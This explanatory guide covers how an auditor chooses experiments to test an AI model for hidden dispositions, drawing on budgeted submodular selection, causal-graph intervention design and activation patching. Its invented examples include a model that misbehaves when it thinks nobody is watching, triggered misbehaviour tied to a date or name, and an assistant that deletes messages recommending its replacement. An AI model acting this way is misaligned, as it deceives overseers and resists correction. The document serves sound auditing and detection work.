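With a budget of 5 units, greedy selection yields less information than starting with the fine-tuning probe. The auditor spends 2 units on the red-team batch and 1 on the patching sweep, which together yield 0.086 bits. The remaining 2 units are not enough for the probe, which would have yielded 0.125 bits if the auditor had run it first.

The loss can be much worse than this. Suppose one experiment costs 1 unit and yields 0.002 bits, and another costs 100 units and yields 0.1 bits. With a budget of 100, an auditor who chooses by the ratio of information to cost runs the small experiment, has too little left for the large one, and gets 2% of the information they could have had. More extreme numbers can bring that percentage as close to zero as one likes. *A Refined Analysis of Submodular Greedy* (Kulik, Schwartz and Shachnai, 2021) points out that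 greedy selection by ratio therefore guarantees no minimum share of the achievable information.

A simple repair is to take the better of the greedy set and the best single experiment that fits the budget. With a budget of 5, the auditor then chooses the fine-tuning probe. The repair is old, but its exact guarantee was settled only recently. Kulik and colleagues report that two early papers gave flawed proofs, and later work narrowed the guarantee to between 42.7% and 42.945% of the best possible value. Baliga, Xie and Byju (2026), in *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization*, settled it at about 42.944%. In their worst cases, the auditor should run two large experiments, but the greedy method picks many smaller ones that provide part of the same information, until neither large experiment fits the remaining budget.

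More thorough repairs have better guarantees:

- The auditor can pause after each greedy step, consider adding the single most valuable experiment that still fits, and keep the best set found along the way. Yaroslavtsev, Zhou and Avdiukhin (2019), in *"Bring Your Own Greedy"+Max*, prove that this obtains at least half of the best possible value.
- The auditor can try every possible starting set of up to three experiments and complete each one greedily. This guarantees 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, as Sviridenko (2004), in *A note on maximizing a submodular set function*, proved. Kulik and colleagues show that starting sets of up to two are enough.

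When all experiments cost the same, plain greedy selection guarantees at least 63% of the best achievable value. Krause and Guestrin applied that result to information gain in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012, first presented in 2005). Their main example was choosing where to put temperature sensors in a building. They also proved that no fast algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless P equals NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

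An auditor choosing among ten experiments doesn't need these methods, because there are only 1,024 possible sets and a computer can score all of them. The guarantees matter when each experiment comes in many versions, as in the sandbox environment, which has about 7.4 million possible settings.

These guarantees all cover the worst case, and an auditor can often get a better one for their own menu of experiments. If no set of experiments yields more than the sum of their separate gains, then no affordable set can beat the largest such sum that fits the budget. With a budget of 5, the largest sum is 0.125 bits, from the fine-tuning probe alone, so the probe is certainly the best choice. With a budget of 10, the largest sum is 0.216 bits, and the three cheaper experiments together yield 0.189 bits, which is at least about 88% of the best possible. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*,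 describe bounds of this kind and note that they can be much tighter than the general guarantees.

### What the guarantees assume

The guarantees depend on diminishing returns, which mathematicians call submodularity. Adding an experiment to a small set must help at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. If $F(A)$ is the expected gain from a set of experiments $A$, then for any larger set $B$ that contains $A$, and any experiment $x$ outside $B$,

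$$F(A\cup\{x\})-F(A)\;\ge\;F(B\cup\{x\})-F(B)$$

Information gain doesn't always behave like this, but Krause and Guestrin prove that it does if the results are independent given the target, which in an audit is the answer to the auditor's question. This condition means that if the auditor already knew whether the model had the disposition, one experiment's result wouldn't help them predict another's.

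The condition can fail because the errors in different experiments can be correlated. A red team, for example, tends to miss the same problems each time. If repeated red-team batches were independent given the truth, the auditor could spend the whole budget of 10 on five of them and gain 0.229 bits, more than from any purchase in the table. In the extreme case where all five batches always give the same result, the auditor would gain only 0.062 bits. Errors can also be correlated across different kinds of experiments, for example if one faulty grading model judges both the red-team transcripts and the sandbox trials.

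The condition can also fail in the opposite direction, when experiments are worth more together than apart. Krause and Guestrin give the example of flipping two coins and asking whether they landed the same way up. Seeing one coin gives no information about the answer, but you know it once you have seen both.

An audit could easily have the same structure. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a model behaves differently when there are signs that someone is monitoring it. One experiment measures how often the model misbehaves when those signs are present, and another measures how often it does so when they are absent. If the auditor has no idea what either rate will be, either measurement alone has an expected gain of zero, because a high rate is equally compatible with both answers. The two measurements together answer the question, but an auditor who scores experiments one at a time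 would run neither.

A milder version occurs when a disposition can take several forms. Suppose the 10% prior is split evenly between a model that misbehaves after seeing a certain date and one that misbehaves after seeing a certain name, and the auditor has a perfect test for each. One test yields 0.186 bits, but both together yield 0.469, about 2.5 times as much, because a model is only clear once it has passed both. The auditor can restore diminishing returns by changing the question from "does the model have the disposition?" to "which form does it have, if any?" However, the calculation then also counts information that only distinguishes one dangerous form from another, which the auditor may not need before deciding whether to release the model.

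*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) shows that trying to answer an overly detailed question can require many more tests. In audit terms, suppose a model's behaviour has 100 equally likely explanations, one of which is dangerous, and the auditor has a separate test for each. To find out whether the model is dangerous, the auditor only needs to run the test for the dangerous explanation. An auditor who ranks tests by how well they narrow down the explanation would rate all 100 equally and need about 50 tests on average to finish.

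### Re-ranking after each result

So far the auditor has chosen the whole set in advance. They can often do better by looking at each result before choosing the next experiment. Suppose an agent starts to misbehave once a conversation passes some unknown length, there are 64 possible lengths, and every test gives a clear answer. An auditor who tests the middle of the remaining range each time needs 6 tests to find the length, while one who has to fix the plan in advance needs 63 to be sure of finding it.

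On the invented menu, the result of the red-team batch changes what should come next. After a negative result, the patching sweep yields 0.022 bits per unit of cost and the fine-tuning probe 0.019. After a positive result, the probe yields 0.073 and the sweep 0.067, so their order reverses. The auditor has to recalculate these values because the batch result changes the prior, even though the hit rates and false-alarm rates stay the same.

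Golovin and Krause studied when this step-by-step approach is close to the best possible plan. They require a stronger form of diminishing returns, called adaptive submodularity, in which the expected benefit of an experiment never increases as results come in, whatever those results are. If this condition holds, more results never make matters worse on average, and all experiments cost the same, then re-ranking after each result achieves at least 63% of the benefit of the best adaptive plan. They extend their results to unequal costs by ranking experiments on benefit per unit of cost. The guarantee weakens gradually as the auditor's estimates get worse. For example, if errors in the prior lead the auditor to pick an experiment only half as good as the best one at every step, the guarantee falls from 63% to 39%.

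Information gain does not always meet this condition. In the invented menu, for example, the fine-tuning probe's expected gain rises from 0.125 to 0.364 bits after a positive red-team result. Diminishing returns hold on average over the red-team results, which is enough when the auditor chooses a set in advance, but not after every individual result.

Golovin and colleagues constructed a case in which this ruins the step-by-step approach. A small version has 64 possible dispositions, each of which comes in two variants, and the auditor needs to find the disposition but does not care about the variant. There are three sorts of test:

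- One test reveals the variant, which says nothing about the disposition.
- Six tests each divide the dispositions into two halves, but the auditor can interpret the result only if they know the variant.
- Sixty-four tests each check for a single disposition.

The best plan is to find the variant first and then run the six halving tests, which takes 7 tests. But at the start, the variant test and each halving test have an expected gain of zero, so an auditor who always chooses the highest immediate gain checks the dispositions one by one, which takes about 32 tests on average. With 1,024 dispositions, the best plan takes 11 tests and checking one by one takes about 512. Ranking by immediate decision value fails in the same way.

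Calibration runs in an audit resemble the variant test. Checking whether a lie detector works on the model being audited determines how the auditor should interpret every later result from the detector, even though the check reveals nothing about the model's dispositions.

Golovin and colleagues propose a score that avoids this problem. The auditor lists every pair of hypotheses that would lead to different verdicts and weights each pair by the product of the two hypotheses' probabilities. An experiment eliminates a pair when its result rules out at least one of the two hypotheses. The auditor then chooses the experiment that, on average, eliminates the most weight per unit of cost. In the example above, the variant test eliminates three quarters of the weight, so it no longer looks worthless.

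Golovin and colleagues prove that the average cost of this approach is at most $2\ln(1/p_{\min})+1$ times the lowest possible, where $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. For the small example this factor is almost 11, too loose to be useful. The bound becomes useful for long lists of hypotheses, because it grows slowly while the potential loss from ranking by immediate gain grows almost in proportion to the length of the list.

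Ranking by information gain usually does better than this constructed case suggests. Golovin and colleagues simulated people choosing between gambles, and compared ways of selecting questions to find out which of four economic theories described each person. Information gain beat choosing questions at random. Decision value, applied one question at a time, did significantly worse than random. A fast approximation to the researchers' own score did best when the theories' parameters were known, but information gain was marginally ahead when the parameters were uncertain. *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) proves that ranking by information gain is close to optimal for a class of problems with noisy tests. The guarantee requires results that separate the hypotheses clearly enough, and it fails in some examples because the tests are too noisy.

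Information gain is therefore a reasonable default for an auditor, but experiments that make other experiments more useful need separate consideration. The easiest way to account for them is to add combinations of experiments to the list of options, such as "calibrate the detector, then run it", each with one cost and one joint gain.

Neither kind of guarantee covers experiments that change what the auditor is studying, as Golovin and Krause note. An auditor can mostly avoid this problem by starting each experiment from a fresh copy of the model.

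### Set-up costs and parallel experiments

Evaluating experiments as packages also helps when they share set-up costs. The methods above assume that the cost of a set is the sum of its separate costs, which is wrong if several experiments need the same software. In another invented case, a patching sweep costs 1 unit to run, but the auditor must first spend 3 units on tools. A single sweep yields 0.007 bits per unit of cost and ranks last on the menu. Three independent sweeps cost 6 units together and yield 0.080 bits, or 0.013 per unit, which is level with the sandbox campaign. Once the tools are paid for, the auditor should count only the running cost when ranking further sweeps.

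*Designing Informative Actions* (Arxidin, Zeng and colleagues, November 2026) illustrates how much the size of an experiment matters when there is a fixed cost. It scored experiments proposed by language models on their information per unit of cost, using 30 invented research problems, each about which of six components explained a system's improved performance. An experiment removes one or more components and repeats the measurement between 2 and 12 times, which gives 693 possible designs. Each experiment costs 1 unit for set-up, plus 0.6 for each component removed and 0.35 for each repetition. Budgets were 4, 6 or 8 units, and a design that exceeded the budget scored zero. A score of 100% means the design was as efficient as the best one within budget.

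Very small experiments did badly. Removing only the most likely component and measuring twice scored 10.7%, while a random choice among the affordable designs averaged 44.3%. Always removing all six components with five repetitions scored only 15.2%, because it costs 6.35 units, which exceeds two of the three budgets.

In the main comparison, models that only named the type of experiment scored 13.4%, while models that had to specify the full design scored between 53% and 77%, depending on the model and its settings. This gap exaggerates the models' skill, because when they named only the type, a fixed procedure filled in the missing details and always chose small designs. Random affordable designs scored 44.3%, so the weakest full-design result is only a modest improvement. Still, an item in an audit plan such as "run a fine-tuning probe" has no definite cost or expected gain until somebody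 decides how much data to use and how many times to repeat the training.

Arxidin and colleagues also asked 18 people who reported graduate research experience to compare proposed experiments in 60 scenarios based on published papers. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.73 with a ranking by information per unit of cost, which is fairly strong agreement, though each ranking covered only four proposals. Nobody ran the experiments, so the study cannot show that researchers would have learned more from the high-scoring ones.

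A deadline limits how often the auditor can re-rank experiments after seeing results. If every experiment takes three days and the auditor has a week, they can change course only once or twice. Running several experiments in parallel saves time, but the auditor must then choose them without seeing each other's results. They should still choose the batch one experiment at a time, asking how much each would add, on average, to those already chosen. Taking the experiments with the highest individual ratios could fill the batch with near-duplicates, such as four sets of similar red-team attacks. A sensible compromise is to work in a few rounds, running cheap, varied experiments in parallel first and then using the results to choose a more expensive one.

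### Looking ahead as the budget shrinks

An auditor can avoid the weaknesses of step-by-step ranking by looking ahead. They consider each possible experiment, each result it might give, the best experiment to run after that result, and so on until the budget runs out. They then choose the first experiment that leads to the best expected final outcome. Four experiments with two results each give only 633 sequences to check, including partial ones. With ten experiments, looking three steps ahead means checking about 6,100. A computer can do this easily, but the auditor needs the probability of every sequence of results.

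When an auditor looks ahead, the value of an experiment depends on how much budget will be left after it. *Choosing What to Observe* (Liu, Li and colleagues, November 2026) isolates this effect with a simple task. A form contains two price tables, and a routing field indicates which one holds the answer. An agent can look closely at only a few parts of the form before giving a yes-or-no answer.

With two looks, the agent should read the routing field and then the table it points to, which always gives the right answer. With one look, the routing field is useless, because the agent would know where the answer was but still have to guess it, with a 50% chance of being right. Opening either table raises that to 75%, because half the time it is the relevant table and otherwise the agent can still guess.

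Liu and colleagues compared a program that considered only the next look with one that planned for all the remaining looks. With one look, both answered 22 of 30 cases correctly. With two looks, the program that planned ahead answered all 30 correctly, while the other answered 21.

Liu and colleagues then gave five open-weight vision-language models (downloadable models that process both images and text) 40 pairs of decisions each. The two decisions in a pair differed only in the number of looks left. None of the models made the correct switch in any pair. Two chose the routing field every time, and a third did so in 39 of the 40 pairs. If they had tested only decisions with two looks left, these three models would have appeared to plan well.

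Some models did adapt to the budget. GPT-5 mini switched correctly in all 48 of its pairs when it had an image and a written map of the form. GPT-4.1 switched in none of its 48 pairs when it had the image, but in 44 when it had only the map. The five open-weight models had to answer without a reasoning phase and have related language components. All the models in the study are also well behind the best available in December 2026, so the result is weak evidence of what current agents can do.

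In longer tasks with three looks, three of the open-weight models lost less than 1 percentage point of expected accuracy through their choice of first look, but between 22 and 27 points through their second and third choices combined. They often failed to use what they had just learned. In one case, a model read a field that pointed to one part of the form and then opened a different part.

An auditor who delegates the choice of experiments to an AI agent should therefore check its later choices as well as its first, and could vary the stated budget to see whether the plan changes. It may be safer to calculate each option's value separately and give the results to the agent. In a harder version of the task, GPT-4.1 made the best choice in 48 of 96 cases, and in 44 when given a worksheet that looked only one step ahead. When Liu and colleagues supplied the expected accuracy of each option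 over both remaining looks, it made the best choice in all 96. However, many of the choices were close, and expected accuracy improved by only about half a percentage point.

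## What does research on learning causal graphs say about where to intervene?

Suppose an auditor finds from past records that an AI assistant behaved well in 93% of the sessions whose prompt mentioned monitoring, but in only 77% of the others. (All figures about this assistant are invented.) The mention may make the assistant behave better, which would be worrying because it suggests that the assistant behaves worse when it thinks nobody is watching. Or companies may mention monitoring mostly in compliance work, where the assistant may behave better anyway.

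The two explanations have different causal graphs, which are diagrams where an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first directly changes the second. In the first explanation, an arrow runs from the mention to the behaviour. In the second, arrows run from the kind of task to both the mention and the behaviour.

Collecting more records won't help if they don't include the kind of task, because both graphs can produce the same figures. Suppose half of all sessions are compliance work, and 90% of compliance prompts mention monitoring, compared with 10% of other prompts. The assistant behaves well in 95% of compliance sessions and 75% of other sessions, whether or not the prompt mentions monitoring. Although the mention has no effect, the records still show good behaviour in 93% of sessions with it and 77% of sessions without it.

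The auditor can tell the two graphs apart by taking the same tasks and tossing a coin to decide whether each prompt mentions monitoring, so that the mention no longer depends on the kind of task. If the mention improves behaviour directly, the gap of 16 percentage points remains. If the kind of task explains the whole gap, the assistant behaves well in 85% of sessions with or without the mention.

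### Graphs that no amount of observation can separate

Recording more variables helps up to a point. If the records show the kind of task, the auditor can compare sessions of the same kind. Even if the gap then disappears, the mention may still improve behaviour by leading users who see the notice about monitoring to bring more respectable tasks. In that case, one arrow runs from the mention to the task and another from the task to the behaviour. Under both this graph and the compliance graph, the mention and the behaviour are correlated overall but unrelated within each kind of task.

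Graphs like these are Markov equivalent, meaning they imply the same facts about which variables are independent, both overall and when other variables are held fixed. Zemplenyi and Miller explain a simple test for this in *Bayesian optimal experimental design for inferring causal structure*. Two graphs are equivalent if they connect the same pairs of variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and have the same places where two unconnected variables both point at a third. Both graphs here connect the mention to the task and the task to the behaviour, and neither has two arrows pointing at the same variable, so they are equivalent. Without further assumptions, the auditor cannot tell them apart even with unlimited records. An experiment in live use can distinguish them, because the auditor can switch the notice on and off at random and see whether users bring different tasks.

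### The cheapest way to settle every arrow

One line of research starts with the causal graphs that are consistent with observational data and looks for the cheapest set of experiments that determines the direction of every arrow. *Cost-Optimal Learning of Causal Graphs* (Kocaoglu, Dimakis and Vishwanath, 2017) explains why setting a variable at random reveals the direction of every arrow that touches it. The variable's usual causes no longer affect it, so any neighbour still related to it must be an effect, and any neighbour no longer related to it must be a cause.

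Researchers can then infer the direction of some other arrows without an experiment. Suppose A causes B, B is directly connected to C, and A is not directly connected to C. Then B must cause C. If C caused B, A and C would both point at B, a pattern the observational data would already have shown.

An experimenter can find the direction of every causal connection in fewer experiments by changing several variables at once. Each connection needs at least one experiment that changes exactly one of the two variables it joins. If eight variables are all connected to each other, the experimenter can give each a different three-digit code of zeros and ones, then run one experiment per digit, changing the variables that have a one in that position. Any two codes differ in at least one digit, so three experiments determine the direction of all 28 connections. Changing one variable at a time would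 take seven experiments to guarantee the same result.

Kocaoglu and colleagues give each variable an intervention cost, which is infinite if nobody can set the variable. In a study of smoking and cancer, for instance, forcing people to smoke would have a very high cost and assigning them cancer an infinite one. The cheapest plan finds the group of unconnected variables with the highest total cost, leaves that group alone, and intervenes on all the others. A computer can find this plan quickly if the number of experiments is unlimited.

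In the monitoring example, suppose changing the mention costs 1 unit, assigning tasks at random costs 5, and nobody can set the behaviour directly. The method would select random assignment because it settles both connections, whichever way they run. But the auditor also knows that the behaviour comes after the task, so only the arrow between the mention and the task is in doubt, and changing the mention settles it for 1 unit. An auditor should therefore write down what they already know about the order of events before planning experiments.

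Planning gets harder when a deadline limits the number of experiments. In *Experimental Design for Cost-Aware Learning of Causal Graphs*, Lindgren, Kocaoglu and colleagues (2018) prove that finding the cheapest plan is then NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They also give a greedy method whose plans cost at most slightly more than twice the minimum if the limit allows a few more experiments than strictly necessary. In simulations, its plans cost almost the minimum, and it took 5 seconds on graphs with 10,000 variables, compared with 128 seconds for an exact solver.

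In simulations that changed at most ten variables at a time, Lindgren and colleagues also found that allowing 561 experiments instead of 510 reduced the total cost by 22%. They cite an earlier robot scientist that ran its own experiments on yeast genes and learned the same causal structure much more cheaply by taking the price of materials into account.

### What a fixed number of experiments can settle

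An auditor with a fixed budget may not be able to settle every arrow. Ghassami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2018), in *Budgeted Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning*, ask how many arrows an experimenter can settle with a set number of experiments, each of which changes one variable. The experimenter chooses all the experiments in advance, so they can run them in parallel:

1. Use observational data to find the connections and whatever directions the data settle.
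2. Draw many random graphs from the Markov equivalence class, which is the set of all graphs that fit equally well.
3. For each variable, imagine changing it in each of these graphs. Count the arrows that this would settle, including those that follow by logic, and take the average.
4. Choose the variable with the highest average.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, counting only the arrows that the earlier choices would not settle, until the budget runs out.

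This is greedy selection, with its usual guarantee of about 63% of the best achievable value. It did much better in tests. On random graphs with 20 variables, three experiments determined the direction of more than 90% of the arrows that observation had left open. On graphs with ten variables and a budget of two experiments, the method determined 90% of these directions, and the best possible pair determined 91.6%. On five gene networks with 100 variables each, five experiments determined at least 65%, though the method started from the correct equivalence class, which real data would rarely provide.

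Ghassami and colleagues also tried choosing the variables with the most unsettled connections. This did worse than choosing at random, possibly because well-connected variables are often connected to each other, so experiments on them settle many of the same arrows.

Elrefaey and Pan (2025), in *From Observation to Orientation*, plan again after every round. Their method uses integer programming, a way of optimising a large set of yes-or-no choices, to pick the variables that would test the most undecided connections if changed. It can limit both the cost and the number of variables changed at once.

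How much planning saved over random choice depended heavily on the graph. On a benchmark graph with 109 variables, one of which is connected to 106 others, planning saved a median of more than 40 rounds because progress depended on changing that one variable. On another graph, with 724 variables, it saved almost nothing because observation had already settled many of the arrows. Elrefaey and Pan left costs out of these simulations and assumed that every test gives the right answer, so the savings would probably be smaller in practice. Still, it makes sense that careful ranking would also help an audit most when a few experiments are far more informative than the rest, and would matter little when the options are all about equally good.

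### Choosing by expected information

A Bayesian experimenter gives each graph a probability and chooses the intervention with the highest expected information gain. Tong and Koller developed a method of this kind in 2001, as did Murphy. According to Zemplenyi and Miller, both methods need a lot of computing, because they calculate the probability of the results for every sampled graph and every possible intervention. Zemplenyi and Miller's own method avoids most of this work:

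1. Collect observational data, then draw many graphs, with more probable graphs appearing more often.
2. For each possible intervention, sort the graphs into groups that predict the same result. One simple rule groups graphs that agree on which variables the intervention would affect.
3. Calculate the entropy of the predicted result, using the share of graphs in each group as its probability.
4. Run the intervention with the highest entropy, update the probabilities and start again. Stop when little uncertainty remains or the budget runs out.

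Choosing the experiment with the least predictable result is safe here because the calculation assumes the experimenter repeats each experiment often enough to average out the noise. The result then shows which group contains the true graph, so the information gained equals the entropy of the groups.

Zemplenyi and Miller tested the method on a simulated network of ten variables, starting with 1,000 observations and then running six interventions with 1,000 samples each. It needed far fewer interventions than random choice to get as close to the true graph. Five different rules for grouping the graphs did about equally well, so an auditor may not need to find the best one. With only 20 samples per intervention, the method's graphs were less accurate but it still clearly beat random choice, which is encouraging for an auditor whose budget doesn't cover thousands of runs.

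An experimenter has to choose both which variable to change and what value to give it. For example, an auditor testing the effect of monitoring could add a vague line about privacy to the prompt, or a statement that a named person is reading every message. In *Interventions, Where and How?*, Tigas, Annadani and colleagues search for the most informative value of each variable and then compare the variables. In simulations with 50 variables, this worked better than always setting the chosen variable to zero. Drawing values from the range in the observational data did worse than using zero, perhaps because there was little left to learn from common values. An auditor may similarly learn more from an unusually explicit mention of monitoring than from another typical one.

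Tigas and colleagues also compared ways of choosing a batch of experiments. Repeating the single best experiment throughout the batch did much worse than choosing a varied batch. On simulated gene data, their method clearly beat random choice on two of four networks, but random choice was competitive on the other two.

### Learning only what the audit needs

An auditor rarely needs the complete graph. For example, they can find out whether monitoring affects an assistant's behaviour without knowing why compliance prompts are longer than others. *Active Bayesian Causal Inference* (Toth, Lorch and colleagues) lets the experimenter name a question that a complete causal model would answer, such as how strongly one variable affects another. The method keeps probabilities for whole causal models, including the strength and shape of each effect, but it chooses each experiment by how much the result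 should reveal about that question.

Suppose, for example, that exactly one of three factors improves the assistant's behaviour. The auditor gives a 40% probability to the mention of monitoring, 40% to the kind of task, and 20% to the formal wording that often comes with that mention. Each experiment changes one factor and, with enough repetitions, shows clearly whether it affects the behaviour.

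| Invented experiment | Information about the full explanation (bits) | Information about whether the mention matters (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Change the mention | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| Change the task | 0.971 | 0.420 |
| Change the wording | 0.722 | 0.171 |

Changing the mention and changing the task are equally good interventions for an auditor who wants the full explanation. If the auditor only wants to know whether the mention matters, changing the mention answers the question completely, while changing the task provides less than half as much information.

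Toth and colleagues tested the approach on simulated systems of five variables, asking how setting the third variable to various values affects the fifth. Choosing experiments to answer this question worked better than choosing them to learn the graph or the complete causal model. It also did best, from about the tenth experiment onwards, when the experimenter could not set the third variable directly. Auditors often face the same limit. For example, they can't directly set a model's belief that someone is watching, so they have to change something else, such as the prompt.

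If the auditor doesn't yet know what the question will be, learning the complete model is a reasonable fallback, since it came second in the same test. But in a larger simulation with 20 variables, experiments chosen to learn the complete model led to only marginally better predictions of the effects of interventions than random experiments did. The random experiments were a strong baseline because they varied both which variable was intervened on and the value it was set to.

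### How well the methods transfer to AI models

Researchers have tested these methods on simulated systems, standard benchmark graphs and biological data, so the savings they report are weak evidence about audits of AI models. An auditor can still check which of the methods' assumptions hold for an AI model.

Most of these assumptions hold when the auditor varies prompts and scenarios. The auditor can set almost any feature at random, so no hidden cause can affect both that feature and the behaviour. The auditor also knows that the prompt comes before the behaviour. Toth and colleagues exclude loops, which conversations create because an assistant's reply influences the user's next message, but the auditor can avoid them by treating each turn as a separate variable. A model may also not believe what a prompt says. Randomly choosing whether the prompt mentions a fact doesn't fully control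 whether the model believes it, so the belief could affect behaviour even if the mention doesn't.

Inside a neural network, the auditor already knows the wiring and the direction of every arrow, because each layer computes its values from earlier ones. Methods for finding directions with few experiments therefore don't help. The auditor still has to find out which connections matter for a particular behaviour. Zemplenyi and Miller's rule for choosing experiments is useful for this, because they derive it for any question with a finite number of answers. The auditor can replace the graphs with hypotheses such as "the middle layers carry the information about monitoring", then look for the activation patch whose predicted effect divides the hypotheses most evenly.

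*Experimental Design for Causal Effect Identification* (Akbari, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2022) notes that observation alone is enough to work out every causal effect if the experimenter knows the graph and there are no hidden common causes. But that result requires every combination of values to have some chance of occurring. A network doesn't meet this requirement, because a component's inputs determine its value exactly, so records of normal runs never show the component changing while its inputs stay the same. The auditor has to make that change to see its effect.

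Hidden common causes become possible again if the auditor works with a few summary variables instead of the whole network. Suppose one score measures whether the model represents that it is being watched, and another measures whether it is planning to deceive. Anything the auditor left out of the graph could influence both scores.

Akbari and colleagues study a version of this problem in which the experimenter knows the graph, some common causes are hidden, and the cost of intervening differs between variables. They look for the lowest-cost set of interventions that identifies one chosen effect, which can cost much less than identifying every effect. Finding the exact answer can take a very long time on large graphs, but their faster methods came close to the minimum cost on random graphs. An auditor who can overwrite any activation may not need this, because they can change the component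 of interest directly. The results are more relevant to an auditor who can't access that component.

The number of variables is a more basic obstacle. Ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ different graphs without loops. The Bayesian simulations described above had at most 50 variables, while a large language model can compute many millions of activations for one prompt. The auditor therefore has to group activations into larger components before ranking any experiments, and a bad grouping can hide the component that matters.

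Networks can also contain components that substitute for each other, which undermines the guarantee that Ghassami and colleagues prove. Their proof relies on changing two variables together revealing nothing more, in their setting, than changing each separately. But if either of two components is enough to suppress bad behaviour, patching one changes nothing because the other still suppresses it, and only patching both exposes the behaviour. The auditor's options should therefore include some joint patches.

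Patching can also push a network into states it would never reach by itself. Research on causal graphs generally assumes that an intervention changes its target and leaves the rest of the system working as usual. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) use simple geometry to show how patching can break this assumption. If a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1, copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is about 41% further from the centre than any natural state. The researchers also found shifts away from natural states in real networks, with three common intervention methods.

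Some of these shifts are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute. Others activate pathways that the network doesn't normally use, so the output may match the auditor's hypothesis for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues reduced the shifts in a 7-billion-parameter model by penalizing unnatural states when training the intervention method, which remained as accurate as before. They present this as a first step.

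A cheaper precaution is to test the same hypothesis by changing the prompt. Suppose the assistant misbehaves after the auditor patches out its internal signs that it is being monitored. The patch may have removed a real restraint, or it may have pushed the network into a state where it malfunctions. Deleting the mention of monitoring from an ordinary prompt leaves the network in a state it could reach in normal use. If the assistant still behaves well, the auditor should doubt the result of the patch.

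## Which internal components are worth patching?

An auditor patching a model's activations has to choose which ones, because a large model has too many to test one by one. Common choices are a whole layer, a single neuron, or an attention head, a part of a layer that moves information between words in the prompt.

### One patching experiment

Take an invented assistant that reads a message and answers "Delete" or "Forward". It deletes a message that recommends replacing the assistant, but forwards the same message if it recommends replacing the printer. The auditor wants to know which heads produce the difference. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard procedure, which takes three runs:

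1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt that produces the behaviour (the message about the assistant), and the auditor saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads the matched prompt that doesn't produce the behaviour (the message about the printer).
3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted prompt again, but the auditor overwrites one head's activations with those from the clean run.

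The auditor compares the runs by their logits, the raw scores that the model gives to possible next words before it turns them into probabilities. Suppose the logit for "Delete" minus the logit for "Forward" is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and −1 in the patched run. The recovery score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{patched}-\text{corrupted}}{\text{clean}-\text{corrupted}}=\frac{-1-(-2)}{3-(-2)}=0.2$$

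A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Zhang and Nanda recommend logits over probabilities because a probability already close to zero can hardly fall further, which can hide heads that work against the behaviour.

The auditor can also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and see which patches stop the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two directions can give different answers. If the behaviour needs two heads together, restoring one does nothing, but disrupting either one stops it. If either head is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but disrupting one has no effect. An auditor who doesn't know how the heads combine should test both directions, which doubles the number of patched runs.

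### Screening with gradients

A model with 80 layers of 64 heads has 5,120 heads. Patching each one on 100 pairs of prompts takes 512,000 patched runs, or about three days of computing at an assumed half a second per run. Models have many more neurons than heads. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion places to patch a neuron when the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla reads a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). At the same speed, patching all of them on a single pair of prompts would take about 43 years.

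Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large components and then looking inside the important ones. Patching 80 whole layers takes 8,000 runs, and patching every head in the five most important layers takes another 32,000. This takes over 90% fewer runs than patching every head in all 80 layers, but it can miss two heads in the same layer whose effects cancel out.

Attribution patching is much cheaper because it estimates the effect of every patch at once:

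$$\hat{\Delta}=(a'-a)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is a component's activation in the run the auditor would change, $a'$ is the activation that would replace it, and $M$ is the difference in logits. The last term is the gradient, which measures how fast $M$ changes when the activation changes slightly. The method multiplies this gradient by the full change in activation, which assumes that the gradient stays constant over that change. One backward pass, which works back through the network from the output, gives the gradient for every component. Each pair of prompts therefore needs only two forward passes (ordinary runs) and one backward pass.

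The estimates are rough, so Kramár and colleagues use them to decide what to patch first. If a backward pass takes about as much computing as two forward passes, the options compare as follows.

| Plan for 5,120 heads and 100 pairs | Unpatched runs and screening | Patched runs | Total, in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch every head | 200 | 512,000 | 512,200 |
| Patch layers, then the heads in the best five | 200 | 40,000 | 40,200 |
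| Screen by gradient, then patch the top 50 heads | 400 | 5,000 | 5,400 |

The third plan needs about 1/95 as much computing as the first and takes about 45 minutes instead of three days. With that plan, the staff time to write good prompt pairs will probably cost more than the computing.

### What the screen misses

Running exact patching on the top 50 heads reveals any that the screen overrated. It doesn't reveal heads that the screen wrongly ranked low, because the auditor never patches them. Kramár and colleagues identify two common causes of these misses.

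One cause is saturation. A head divides its attention among the words of the prompt, and once nearly all of it is on one word, small changes to the inputs that control the attention barely affect it. Suppose the attention on a word is $1/(1+e^{-s})$ and a patch changes $s$ from 6 to −2. The attention falls from 99.8% to 11.9%, a drop of 88 percentage points. But the curve is almost flat at 6, so the gradient predicts a drop of only 2 points.

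The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the score by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through its influence on later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the reduction by 10%, the estimate is 0.1, a tenth of the true effect.

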